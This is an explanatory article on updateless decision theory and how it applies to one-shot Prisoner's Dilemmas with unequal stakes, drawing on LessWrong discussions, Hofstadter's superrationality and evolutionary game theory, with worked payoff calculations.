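# Updateless decision theory and one-shot bargains with unequal stakes

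## Choosing a policy before knowing one's situation

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent works out which plan looked best before it learned anything about its own circumstances, and keeps to that plan after learning them. The theory grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a web forum that the artificial intelligence writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the theory's first statement, a post by Wei Dai, to 13 August of that year; the name came later.

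Most of the interest in UDT comes from puzzles in which somebody predicts the agent's choice or several agents reason alike. In one of these, which LessWrong members discussed in November 2010, two players meet once in a game that matters far more to one than to the other. An updateless agent might have been either player, so it seems that it should give way whenever it has less at stake. Judging that claim requires the theory itself and some older ideas about games between people who think alike.

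### Prior, policy and expected utility

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible situations before it learns which one it is in. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it might face. "Take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it" is a policy, while "take the umbrella" is a single action. Utility is a number measuring how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability.

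UDT puts these together in one line. The agent picks the policy π with the largest value of

EU(π) = Σ P(s) × U(π, s)

where s runs over the possible situations, P(s) is the prior probability of s, and U(π, s) is the utility the agent gets in s if π is its policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule more generally as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E). Here f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a way the world might run, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping, f*, before it looks at any input. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X), and as long as it remembers f* it never has to do the calculation again.

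In most decision theories, the agent chooses an action after observing something, x. It discards the situations s that x rules out, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks the action a with the largest value of Σ P(s | x) × U(a, s). The two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory, both work this way, although causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for.

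The two orders usually lead to the same choices. If what the agent does on seeing x affects its payoff only in situations where it sees x, the sum for a whole policy splits into separate sums, one per observation. Each is the updating agent's sum multiplied by a constant, the prior probability of that observation. Dai gave an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability of red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The best policy, which an updating agent also follows, is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two.

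The two orders give different results when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. The formula therefore uses U(π, s), which depends on the whole policy π and not just the action it prescribes in s.

Dai's first version did not quite match the formula. After receiving its input, it looked for the single output with the highest expected utility under the prior. In February 2010 he found a case where this fails. Two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 considers what its output implies about copy 2's. If it implies the same output, both options earn nothing. If it implies the opposite output, both options look equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. Copy 2 reaches A by the same reasoning, and both get nothing. The corrected version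 compares whole policies. The policy "A if 1, B if 2" earns $10 for each copy, so both copies find it and each follows the part for its own number.

LessWrong's article on the theory, *Updateless Decision Theory*, has a simpler case. The agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent using the first version of the theory will take $10 if it happens to expect that it would have taken $10 on the other side. An agent using the corrected version compares "always $20" with "always $10" and takes $20. The correction matters for any game with two unlike sides, because a rule such as "cooperate if I have little at stake, defect if I have much" has the same form as "A if 1, B if 2", and an agent has to evaluate it as a single plan.

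Dai gave his agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities M, including probabilities about what other programs will output if the agent gives a particular output. He admitted that nobody knew how to build one, and the LessWrong article still lists this as an open problem. One can stipulate the probabilities in a small game, but somebody has to justify them when the agent meets a real stranger.

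### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of a choice where updating makes a difference predates updateless decision theory by five months. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagined Omega, a being that predicts choices reliably and never lies. Omega has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and it asks for $100. Omega explains that on heads it would have given $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid the $100 on tails.

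| Policy | Tails (probability 1/2) | Heads (probability 1/2) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on seeing tails ignores the heads outcome, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. The updateless agent weights both outcomes by their prior probabilities, compares an expected gain of $4,950 with nothing, and pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the decision as affecting both branches, whose weights stay the same when the agent learns which branch it is in.

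Nesov set up the problem to rule out the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent could not have signed a contract in advance, because it first heard of the game after the coin had landed. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. He also made the coin deterministic, so no counterpart in a parallel world collects the $10,000. The $100 therefore buys nothing for anyone, and Nesov grants that paying looks absurd from the agent's position. The argument for paying rests entirely on the merits of the policy, and people disagree about whether it still holds once the agent has seen the coin.

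Dai's treatment requires only that choosing to pay should make a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With Nesov's amounts, that margin is tiny, and Omega needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q) dollars. Paying is therefore better when q exceeds 0.505.

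The verdict leans much harder on the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Put Omega and No-mega behind one door, with probability p that No-mega steps out. The policy of paying is now worth 4,950(1 − p) and the policy of refusing 10,000p, and refusing wins once p is above roughly one third. Nesov and others answered that a person who has Omega standing in front of them has no comparable reason to believe in No-mega. Fair enough, but the answer concedes that an updateless agent is only as sensible as the probabilities it starts from. (It also has a whiff of updating about it, as one participant complained.)

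Supporters of UDT emphasize that agents following older decision theories change their preferences partway through this case. An evidential agent would promise to pay before the toss but refuses to pay after it. A causal agent does the same, but the LessWrong article points out that it will promise only if the offer comes before Omega has examined it, because after that it can't causally affect Omega's prediction. An agent with these preferences has a reason to bind itself in advance, or to rewrite itself, whenever it can. UDT removes that reason by having the agent act as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

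### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The bargains at issue have a second player in place of Omega, and the usual model for them is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and credits Albert Tucker with the name and the prison story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Each can keep silent, which counts as cooperating with the other, or confess, which counts as defecting. Each player's payoff depends on both choices:

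| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. So two players who reason this way both defect and get P each, although each would have got more (R) if both had cooperated.

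This argument uses only the order of each player's own payoffs. The encyclopedia notes that the two players' payoffs may be quite different and need not be compared with each other. Multiplying every payoff on one side by a hundred would not remove the dilemma. But the sizes of the payoffs matter to an agent that calculates expected utilities. For symmetric games, theorists often add the condition R ≥ ½(T + S), which means that mutual cooperation is at least as good as an even chance of T or S. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the comparison is 3 against 2.5. An agent that does not know which side it will be on therefore has nothing to gain from a plan in which one side exploits the other. The argument for giving way starts from the fact that unequal stakes can reverse this comparison.

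People also tend to bring too much sympathy to the story. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that hardly anyone prefers walking free while their accomplice serves three years, so a reader who favors cooperation may just be expressing sympathy. He designed a case to exclude it. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that an alien intelligence wants for making paperclips, the one thing it values. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each can cooperate or grab the substance.

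| | Paperclip maker cooperates | Paperclip maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Here the human side truly wants to defect against a cooperator, because letting a billion people die for two paperclips seems monstrous and the paperclip maker feels no pain at losing paperclips. Yet both sides rank the outcomes as before, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

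A commenter who taught game theory replied that the textbooks already have this right, since the entries in a payoff table are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate. Yudkowsky agreed about the definition but complained that the prison story fails to convey it. Another commenter pointed out that if both players give equal weight to their own takings and the other's, each outcome has the same value for both players, so no dilemma can arise. An agent that gave way to a needier opponent out of kindness would be playing that kind of game. The claim about updateless agents is stranger because it concerns agents with no kindness at all.

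### Superrationality

Before UDT, the best-known explanation of why such an agent would ever cooperate came from Douglas Hofstadter, in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column that he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He wrote to twenty friends and offered each a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma against the other nineteen, paying $5, $3, $1 and $0 for T, R, P and S. Each would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

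Hofstadter thought the right answer was to cooperate, and he argued by analogy with arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without influencing each other. Likewise, if reason determines what to do in his game, everyone who reasons well will make the same choice. Either they all cooperate and get $57 each, or they all defect and get $19 each. He called players superrational if they reason well, count on the others to do so, count on the others to count on it, and so on without end. Cooperating for certain is still best if they can randomise. If both players in a single game cooperate with the same probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest at p = 1.

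Hofstadter's friends were not persuaded. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Even the cooperators disappointed him, because the reasons they gave had to do with conscience or reputation. One defector, Sidney Nagel, objected that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. The vote shows that bright people do not reason as Hofstadter wanted, which is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on a stranger's superrationality, but it does not settle what his friends should have done.

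Philosophers still divide on that question as they do over causal and evidential decision theory. Nagel makes the causal argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the evidential argument that requires only a strong enough correlation between the players' moves, not perfect copies. If the other player's move matches one's own with probability q, cooperating is worth qR + (1 − q)S and defecting is worth (1 − q)T + qP. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperation wins when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, which is far higher than the 50.5 per cent that was enough for Omega.

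Another game in the column comes closer still to UDT. Twenty people may each send a telegram, and a billion dollars goes to the sender if exactly one arrives. The superrational solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send only on one chosen face, which gives each player a little under a 2 per cent chance of winning. A player whose roll comes up wrong is certain to win nothing by keeping quiet. Hofstadter's reply was that someone who sends anyway never decided to abide by the die. The player holds to a policy after the luck has gone against it, just as the updateless agent hands over its $100.

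The argument depends on the players being in identical positions, as they are in all these games. Hofstadter's reasoners conclude from the symmetry of their situation that reason dictates the same choice to all of them. *Superrational types* (2018), a formal treatment by Tohmé and Viglizzo, limits the idea to symmetric games for this reason. In other games, two actions may share a name while the players' preferences over the results "may differ wildly", so "we will both cooperate" no longer describes a result that is equally good for both. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends the idea to non-symmetric games, but it has to replace identical reasoning with counterfactuals about how the other player would have acted.

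Symmetry can also be restored by having the players choose complete plans before they know their roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. Each player writes down a move for going first and a rule for going second, a referee assigns the roles with equal chances, and each player's payoff is the average over the two roles. The same method can be applied when the roles are a high-stakes side and a low-stakes side. It does not produce cooperation by itself. In the encyclopedia's game, the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans from which neither player gains by departing alone, is for both players to defect in both roles. To cooperate, the players must also take their choices of plan to be correlated, as Hofstadter's players did. Two strangers who meet once also have no referee, so an updateless agent can only use its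 prior in the referee's place.

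## The skewed dilemma and the argument for giving way

In November 2010, LessWrong members discussed a variation on Yudkowsky's story about humans and a paperclip maker. The post's title calls the game's payoff matrix skewed. Skew is the difference between what the two players stand to gain or lose. The player with little at stake is on the advantaged side, and the player with much at stake is on the disadvantaged side. A player submits if it cooperates while expecting the other to defect, and so takes S, its own worst outcome in the game.

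In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, submitting looks like a mistake, because defecting is the better response to a defector and even superrational players can hope for at most R each. The post suggested that skewed stakes might change this, and that agents who sometimes submit could do better than superrational ones.

### Lives, cents and paperclips

In this story, Omega has an evil twin, Evil-Omega, who is just as trustworthy but abducts people into worse predicaments. A human wakes up in a strange dimension, and Evil-Omega tells them they are about to play a single game against an alien paperclip maximizer like the one in Yudkowsky's story. Each player learns something about how the other makes decisions, and the alien is capable of superrationality.

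The alien has no soul or personality, so the human has no reason to pity it. Jonii, the post's author, described it as "something like an intelligent calculator" on LessWrong (*All of Jonii's Comments + Replies*). The human can't bribe the alien either. A commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later thread about Yudkowsky's story, pointed out that a maximizer that cares only about paperclips in its own universe gains nothing from paperclips humans make in theirs.

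Here are the payoffs in what one might call the lives game. All are losses, with the human's listed first in each cell.

| | Alien cooperates | Alien defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cooperates** | 2 billion lives and misery; 2 paperclips | 5 billion lives and severe torture; nothing |
| **Human defects** | nothing; 8 paperclips | 3 billion lives and torture; 4 paperclips |

Unknown to these two, Evil-Omega has also abducted another LessWrong reader and another maximizer from the same dimension. They are playing the cents game:

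| | Alien cooperates | Alien defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cooperates** | 2 cents; 100 paperclips and 1 change | 8 cents; nothing |
| **Human defects** | nothing; 400 paperclips and 4 changes | 4 cents; 200 paperclips and 2 changes |

The "changes" are small random alterations to the alien's utility function. A maximizer would want to avoid them because they might make it stop trying to produce paperclips.

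Both games are true Prisoner's Dilemmas, with T > R > P > S for each player. Two superrational players who look only at their own game will therefore cooperate, and in the lives game two billion people will die. Judging by the totals across both games, the four players could do far better.

| What happens in the two games | Humans lose | Aliens lose |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 3 billion lives, torture, 4 cents | 204 paperclips, 2 changes |
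| Everyone cooperates | 2 billion lives, misery, 2 cents | 102 paperclips, 1 change |
| The side with less at stake submits | 8 cents | 8 paperclips |
| The side with more at stake submits | 5 billion lives, severe torture | 400 paperclips, 4 changes |

Suppose the alien submits in the lives game and the human submits in the cents game. Compared with cooperating throughout, the humans lose six more cents but save two billion lives. The aliens lose six more paperclips in the lives game but save just over a hundred in the cents game. All four players would have wanted this arrangement if they could have negotiated.

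Each side uses only its own utilities to judge how much more it has at stake in one game than in the other. The humans compare lives with cents, and the aliens compare paperclips with paperclips, so nobody has to weigh a human life against a paperclip to reach this conclusion. However, the two humans must care about the same things, so that the one who loses eight cents is glad of the lives saved in the other game, and the two aliens must likewise value the same paperclips.

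One commenter objected that the best option shouldn't change when all the mistakes become worse by the same factor. That is correct for a single game, but a policy that covers both games trades losses in one against losses in the other, so their relative size matters a great deal. The objection does explain why the superrational players miss the better arrangement, since each considers only one game and sees an ordinary dilemma.

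The post's author left open how players who know about only one game could arrive at the arrangement, but credited Stuart Armstrong with an idea for skewed payoffs. In *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell me*, Armstrong proposed that agents unsure which games they will play should fix one relative measure of value in advance and maximise it.

### From a human habit to an updateless rule

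The first reply in the thread appealed to how people already behave. Suppose one person can gain or lose ten cents, while another might die or win ten billion dollars. With only ten cents at stake, the commenter would let the other person win, and would expect the same if their positions were reversed. People who treat each other this way will do exceptionally well over many such games.

The commenter then recommended that decision-makers in general commit now to this habit of favoring whichever player has more to gain, in the hope that the other player will reason the same way and do likewise. The alien might let the humans win the lives game in exchange for winning the cents game. This could make sense even if only one of the games took place, because the other would be a relevant hypothetical, like the heads outcome in counterfactual mugging.

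Jonii replied that people's success in such games had inspired the post. But that success is hard to interpret as evidence about rational choice, because people who give up ten cents for a stranger may be showing sympathy, as in the prison story. Jonii asked how little one would have to add to a perfectly rational human and a paperclip maximizer before they got the same result.

Another commenter offered an answer later in the thread, while arguing with a sceptic who thought that players couldn't adjust to a game they didn't know about. The commenter suggested that players may not need to know that dilemmas skewed the other way are happening. It might be enough that such dilemmas could be happening, or could have happened, or that a coin decided which player the skew would favor. If an updateless agent's prior gives roughly equal probability to either side of the skew, and its opponent is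 updateless too, then "the straightforward UDT answer", as the commenter called it, is that whoever has less at stake should submit, even if the players' own game is the only one ever played.

That last clause extends the argument well beyond the original story. With two real games, someone on each side actually benefits. A human loses eight cents, and two billion other humans live. An evidential agent who knew about both games and thought the players' choices were correlated could recommend submission without ignoring anything it had learned. With one game and a coin, the human loses eight cents for the sake of people who would have died if the coin had landed differently, so the loss doesn't actually save anyone. The case for submitting then rests only on the merits of the policy, as the case for paying Omega does, and only an updateless agent can still make it.

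Under this rule, the player with less to lose makes the concessions. In ordinary haggling, they usually come from the party that would be hurt more by losing the deal. The word "submit" can mislead here because it suggests a weak player yielding to a strong one, but "disadvantaged" refers only to how much a player stands to lose. Both players have the same choice between cooperating and defecting, and neither has any other power over the other. The disadvantaged player makes no threats, and the advantaged player has nothing special to fear from it.

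This argument does not rely on charity, though charity would also lead the player with little at stake to give way. The maximizer in the lives game is indifferent to human lives. It accepts a loss of eight paperclips instead of two because a policy of accepting such losses saves it a hundred paperclips when its own stakes are high. It would do nothing to help an opponent whose policy did not vary with its own, however much that opponent stood to lose.

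### What the argument assumes

The argument has five premises, and an opponent of the conclusion can reject any of them.

The agent's prior must give it a real chance of being on either side of the skew. An agent that was always certain to have little at stake would never occupy the disadvantaged role, so it has no reason to protect it. The sceptic in the thread pressed this point hardest and demanded evidence that dilemmas skewed the other way are roughly as common.

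The agent must also use that prior to choose its policy, and still follow the policy after learning which side it is on. An advantaged player that updates first, and expects the other to defect, can get only S or P. It defects to get P, the better payoff, and the arrangement fails.

The third premise is correlated choice, meaning that the agent treats the other player's policy as varying with its own because both reason alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies a similar idea to civilizations elsewhere in a very large universe, arguing that if we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they take ours into account. Those civilizations are supposed to exist, whereas in the single skewed game the benefit may go only to the agent itself, in a role it turned out not to have.

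The argument relies on a correlation between the players' policies, not just their moves, because the proposed rule has one player cooperate and the other defect. An agent that expected its opponent to copy its move would compare R with P and cooperate whichever side it was on, and this mutual cooperation loses two billion lives. The agent has to evaluate "cooperate if I am advantaged, defect if I am disadvantaged" as a single plan, as in Dai's corrected version of the theory. One participant in the thread rejected even ordinary superrational cooperation and would have defected in both of Evil-Omega's games. The post's author replied that the whole discussion assumed cooperation between equally rational players.

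The stakes must also differ by enough. How much is enough depends on the payoffs, and a small example makes it possible to calculate.

Finally, the players must be able to tell which of them has more at stake. If each thinks it has more, both defect, and if each thinks it has less, both cooperate. Jonii accepted that each player would need to know at least what sort of utility function the other has.

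### A worked example

Suppose two updateless agents with the same values meet once. The advantaged side's payoffs are T = 0, R = −2, P = −3 and S = −5. These are the human losses in the lives game, with the billions and the torture left out. Subtracting five from each of the payoffs Yudkowsky uses to introduce *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (5, 3, 2 and 0) gives the same numbers.

Every payoff for the disadvantaged player is k times as large, where k is the stakes factor, which is 10 here. That player therefore loses 20 if both players cooperate, 30 if both defect, and 50 if it submits.

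The assumption of correlated choice means that both agents adopt the same policy. Each agent can therefore work out what a shared policy would give it on each side and average the two results. There are four policies without randomisation.

| Policy that both players follow | Payoff if advantaged | Payoff if disadvantaged | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −2 | −20 | −11 |
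| Always defect | −3 | −30 | −16.5 |
| Submit when advantaged, defect when disadvantaged | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Submit when disadvantaged, defect when advantaged | 0 | −50 | −25 |

Submitting when advantaged is best by a wide margin. Compared with mutual cooperation, it leaves the agent worse off by 3 if it turns out to be advantaged and better off by 20 if disadvantaged, an average gain of 8.5 at even odds.

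In that comparison, an agent weighs what it might lose in one role against what it might save in the other, just as the humans weighed cents against lives. Because both amounts are measured in the agent's own utilities, either agent could multiply all its utilities by a hundred, in both roles, without affecting the result. The players' stakes factors can also differ. In Evil-Omega's games, the aliens have exactly fifty times as many paperclips at risk in the cents game as in the lives game, whatever ratio the humans put between their cents and their lives.

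The general condition follows by writing out the averages. At even odds, submission is worth ½(S + kT), and mutual cooperation is worth ½(R + kR). Submission is therefore better when

S + kT > R + kR

or, after rearranging,

k(T − R) > R − S.

The left side is what the disadvantaged player gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating. The right side is what the advantaged player gives up to make that possible. In the example, T − R is 2 and R − S is 3, so k must exceed 1.5.

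If k is 1, the players have equal stakes and the condition becomes T + S > 2R. The usual extra assumption for symmetric games, R ≥ ½(T + S), rules this out. Mutual cooperation is then worth −2 and submission −2.5, so giving way is a bad policy. In this example, it becomes a good one when one player has a little over one and a half times as much at stake as the other.

The threshold depends only on the gaps between payoffs, so the choice of zero doesn't matter. Hofstadter's payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0 have the same two gaps and therefore the same threshold of 1.5. The aliens need a larger skew because their smaller paperclip losses of 0, 2, 4 and 8 make T − R equal to 2 and R − S equal to 6. For them k must be above 3, and their actual factor is 50.

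Cooperating can also be seen as giving a gift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes keeping silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma as a move that benefits the other player, whatever that player does. It gives the example of Bill and Rose, who each have a cap that the other would prefer and must decide whether to keep it or hand it over. In the worked example, the gift has a fixed size. Before multiplying by k, the giver loses 2 and the receiver gains 3, whatever the receiver does in return.

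With k at 10, a gift from the advantaged player lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 30, while a gift from the disadvantaged player lowers its own payoff by 20 and raises the other's by 3. An agent that might be on either side therefore wants only the advantaged player to give. Superrational cooperation has both players give, even though the disadvantaged player's gift reduces their total payoff. Randomising doesn't help, because the effects of the two gifts add up, so each gift is worth making either every time or never.

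The same addition shows roughly how well the players need to know their sides. Suppose each player independently mistakes its side with probability e and acts on that belief. The expected utility of the submission policy then falls to −2.5 − 22.5e, which is still better than −11 as long as e is below 17/45, or about 38 per cent. The policy therefore remains better even when mistakes are fairly common, provided that the stakes are this far apart and both players are equally prone to error. This calculation would not apply to a player that always believed it had more at stake, because that player would never submit.

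### When the odds are uneven

The commenter who stated the argument assumed only "roughly equal" probabilities. The example makes it possible to say how rough they can be. Let p be the agent's prior probability of being on the advantaged side. The submission policy gives −5 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it is worth −5p. Mutual cooperation is worth −2p − 20(1 − p), which simplifies to 18p − 20. Submission is better when

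−5p > 18p − 20

which means when p is below 20/23, or about 87 per cent. For other payoffs, the condition is

p / (1 − p) < k(T − R) / (R − S).

The odds that the agent can accept therefore grow in proportion to the stakes factor.

This is one agent's calculation, and the other agent has its own. If both share the same prior about who will be on which side, one player's chance of being advantaged is the other's chance of being disadvantaged. The second player is advantaged with probability 1 − p, and it gains from the submission policy when 1 − p is below 20/23, in other words when p is above 3/23. Both players therefore gain for any p between 3/23 and 20/23, or from about 13 to 87 per cent. The range depends heavily on k:

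| Stakes factor k | Both players gain when p is between |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | no value of p |
| 2 | 3/7 and 4/7 (43% and 57%) |
| 10 | 3/23 and 20/23 (13% and 87%) |
| 100 | 3/203 and 200/203 (1.5% and 98.5%) |

If the stakes differ by only a factor of two, the agents need a nearly balanced prior, and a small error about the odds could make the bargain a bad one for one of them. When the stakes differ by a factor of a hundred, requiring "roughly equal" odds is far stricter than necessary. An agent that doubts that the sides are balanced may therefore still give way if the skew is extreme enough.

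Outside the range, no policy is best for both players. If p is 0.9, for example, the player who is probably advantaged expects −4.5 from submission and −3.8 from mutual cooperation, so it prefers to cooperate throughout. The other player, whose chance of being advantaged is 0.1, expects −0.5 from submission and −18.2 from mutual cooperation, so it prefers submission. Two agents that know their preferences differ can no longer assume that the same calculation will lead them to the same plan.

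When p rises above 15/16, or about 94 per cent, the player who is probably advantaged does best under the policy in the bottom row of the first table, by which the disadvantaged side submits. At p = 0.95, that policy is worth −2.5 to it, against −2.9 for mutual cooperation and −4.75 for submitting when advantaged. It prefers a 5 per cent risk of losing 50 to making a small sacrifice in the role it nearly always has. The other player would expect −47.5 from the same policy, and so has strong reason to refuse. Unlike a charitable agent, an agent that gives way for the sake of its own other possible role stops doing so once that role becomes unlikely enough.

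### Promising in advance

The commenter who stated the updateless argument also gave a version for people who prefer to think in terms of commitments. An agent doesn't yet know which skewed dilemmas it will meet, so it is in its interest to commit now to giving way to disadvantaged players in future ones, provided that those players have made the same commitment.

When the agents sign, the calculation is the one already worked out. If an agent thinks it is equally likely to be on either side of its next game, and k is 10, the pact is worth −2.5, compared with −11 for a pact of mutual cooperation. Without any pact, two causal agents would both defect and expect −16.5, so the pact improves their expectation by 14. They can see this without accepting updateless decision theory, because their current probabilities are the same as their prior when they haven't yet learned anything about the coming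 game.

The condition that the other player must have made the same promise matters. An agent that promises to submit to everybody and then meets a habitual defector gets −5 when advantaged and −30 when disadvantaged. Its average is −17.5, slightly worse than if it always defected. An agent that makes the promise and breaks it with a faithful partner gets −3 when advantaged, because both players defect, and 0 when disadvantaged, because its partner submits. Its average is −1.5, compared with −2.5 if it keeps its promise. Each player would therefore like to have its promise believed and then break it.

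The sceptic replied that a situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma partly because the players can't make credible commitments. If prisoners could make an enforceable agreement, they could easily reach the best outcome, and contract law solves most real dilemmas this way. The commenter granted that these problems assume credibility, and that a player who can't verify the other's commitment can't use this kind of coordination.

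That is a substantial concession, because a pact between players who can check each other's promises is closer to a contract than to a meeting of strangers, and it has to exist before the game starts. The human who wakes up opposite Evil-Omega, already knowing that only a few cents are at stake, has missed the chance to sign. A causal agent would wish it had signed an hour earlier, when it might still have been the one with billions of lives to lose, but it would still defect. The commenter answered that an agent with the right decision theory doesn't need to have signed earlier. It works out on the spot what it would have wanted to promise and does that, although it still needs some reason to believe that the other player is doing the same.

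## Why the other player must reason the same way

In the worked example, almost everything an agent gains from the submission policy comes from the other player's behavior. The agent loses a little on the advantaged side by giving way, and it profits only if its opponent would have given way with the roles reversed. If the agent's choice has no bearing on what its opponent would do, defecting is the better choice on both sides, even with the same prior and payoffs.

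### Holding the other player's policy fixed

When k is 10 and the odds are even, an agent that breaks its promise to a faithful partner expects −1.5 instead of −2.5. The agent faces the same temptation without any promise if the other player follows the submission policy whatever the agent does. The table shows the value of each agent policy against such a player and against one that always defects.

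| Agent's policy | Other player submits when advantaged | Other player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −12.5 | −27.5 |
| Cooperate only when advantaged | −2.5 | −17.5 |
| Cooperate only when disadvantaged | −11.5 | −26.5 |
| Always defect | −1.5 | −16.5 |

The bottom row is best in both columns. By cooperating when advantaged, the agent loses 2 half the time, an average of 1. Whether it gains 30 the other half of the time depends entirely on the other player. Two players who treat each other's policies as fixed therefore have only one equilibrium, in which both always defect and each expects −16.5.

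A different prior would not change this. If the agent is advantaged with probability p, cooperating when advantaged lowers its expected utility by 2p, which is a loss for any p above zero. Choosing a whole policy in advance does not help either. In the formula for expected utility, U(π, s) depends partly on what the other player does in situation s, and an agent that thinks its opponent's policy is fixed will assume the same behavior for every π. Even two updateless agents will both defect if each thinks the other's policy is fixed.

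### Conditional strategies in animal contests

Biologists have studied such players for decades. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no mutant can do better once the whole population has adopted it. In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, Selten (1988, first published in 1980) applied the idea to contests between animals in different roles, such as owner and intruder. An animal inherits a rule for both roles before chance puts it in one of them, much as an updateless agent chooses a policy before learning its side.

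Selten showed that if two opponents always have different roles, a stable strategy can't involve randomizing. Geritz (2011) reaches the same result in lecture notes by proving that a stable conditional strategy must be a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who departs from it alone does worse. Suppose that in contests between an owner and an intruder, a mutant behaves differently only as the intruder. Its opponents are then all owners, and mutant owners behave like any others, so the new behavior is never used against itself. If it does just as well as the old behavior, nothing stops it from spreading.

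The submission policy fails this test. In a population of submitters, a mutant that always defects expects −1.5, while the rest expect −2.5. The mutants multiply, and once they take over, everyone expects −16.5.

Yet animals can settle disputes by role. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, consider the rule "fight when A, retreat when B" and its reverse. Either can be stable, but only if fighting does enough damage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting against a defector is always better than cooperating with one. If mutual defection in the example cost 6 before multiplying by k, instead of 3, an advantaged player facing a defector would do better to give way, getting −5 instead of −6. The game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents would need no correlation. But the opposite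 convention would also be stable, since a disadvantaged player facing a defector would prefer −50 to −60. That convention is worth −25 to each player instead of −2.5, and mutants arising one at a time could not move a population away from it.

### Updating and correlation

Selten's animals have a rule for each role, as an updateless agent does, but no mutant's behavior makes a difference to its opponent's. The argument for giving way needs both a policy chosen in advance and correlated choice. Here is what each combination plays in the worked example, when both players are of the same kind:

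| | Policies independent | Choices correlated |
|---|---|---|
| **Updates on its side** | Defects on both sides (−16.5) | Cooperates on both sides (−11) |
| **Updateless** | Defects on both sides (−16.5) | Submits when advantaged, defects when disadvantaged (−2.5) |

A player that updates and is correlated with its opponent is the ordinary superrational player, which cooperates because it prefers mutual cooperation (R) to mutual defection (P). However strong the correlation, this player won't submit when it has the advantage, because it gets at least −3 by defecting, whatever its opponent does, and only −5 by submitting.

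Letting this player assume that its opponent copies its whole policy would not help. On the advantaged side, it would choose the policy under which the disadvantaged side submits, hoping for 0. An opponent making the same assumption from the disadvantaged side would choose the reverse. Both would defect, each wrongly assuming that the other had copied its policy.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, provides the mathematics for cases like these. He models cooperation between civilizations too far apart to affect each other, each with a "type" that covers its values and circumstances. He takes the concept of a dependency equilibrium from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and extends it to players who are uncertain about each other's types. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which no player could expect more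 from an action it never takes than from one it does take. Each expectation is conditional on the player taking that action, so the action can be evidence about what the others do. Because one can't condition on an action with probability zero, Treutlein uses a sequence of distributions that give every action some chance and converge to the equilibrium.

He proves that if the players' actions are independent all along that sequence, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, adapted to players with private information. A player's action is then no evidence of what the others will do, so being willing to treat it as evidence makes no difference. When actions can be correlated, any set of definite plans that is at least as good for every type as such a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

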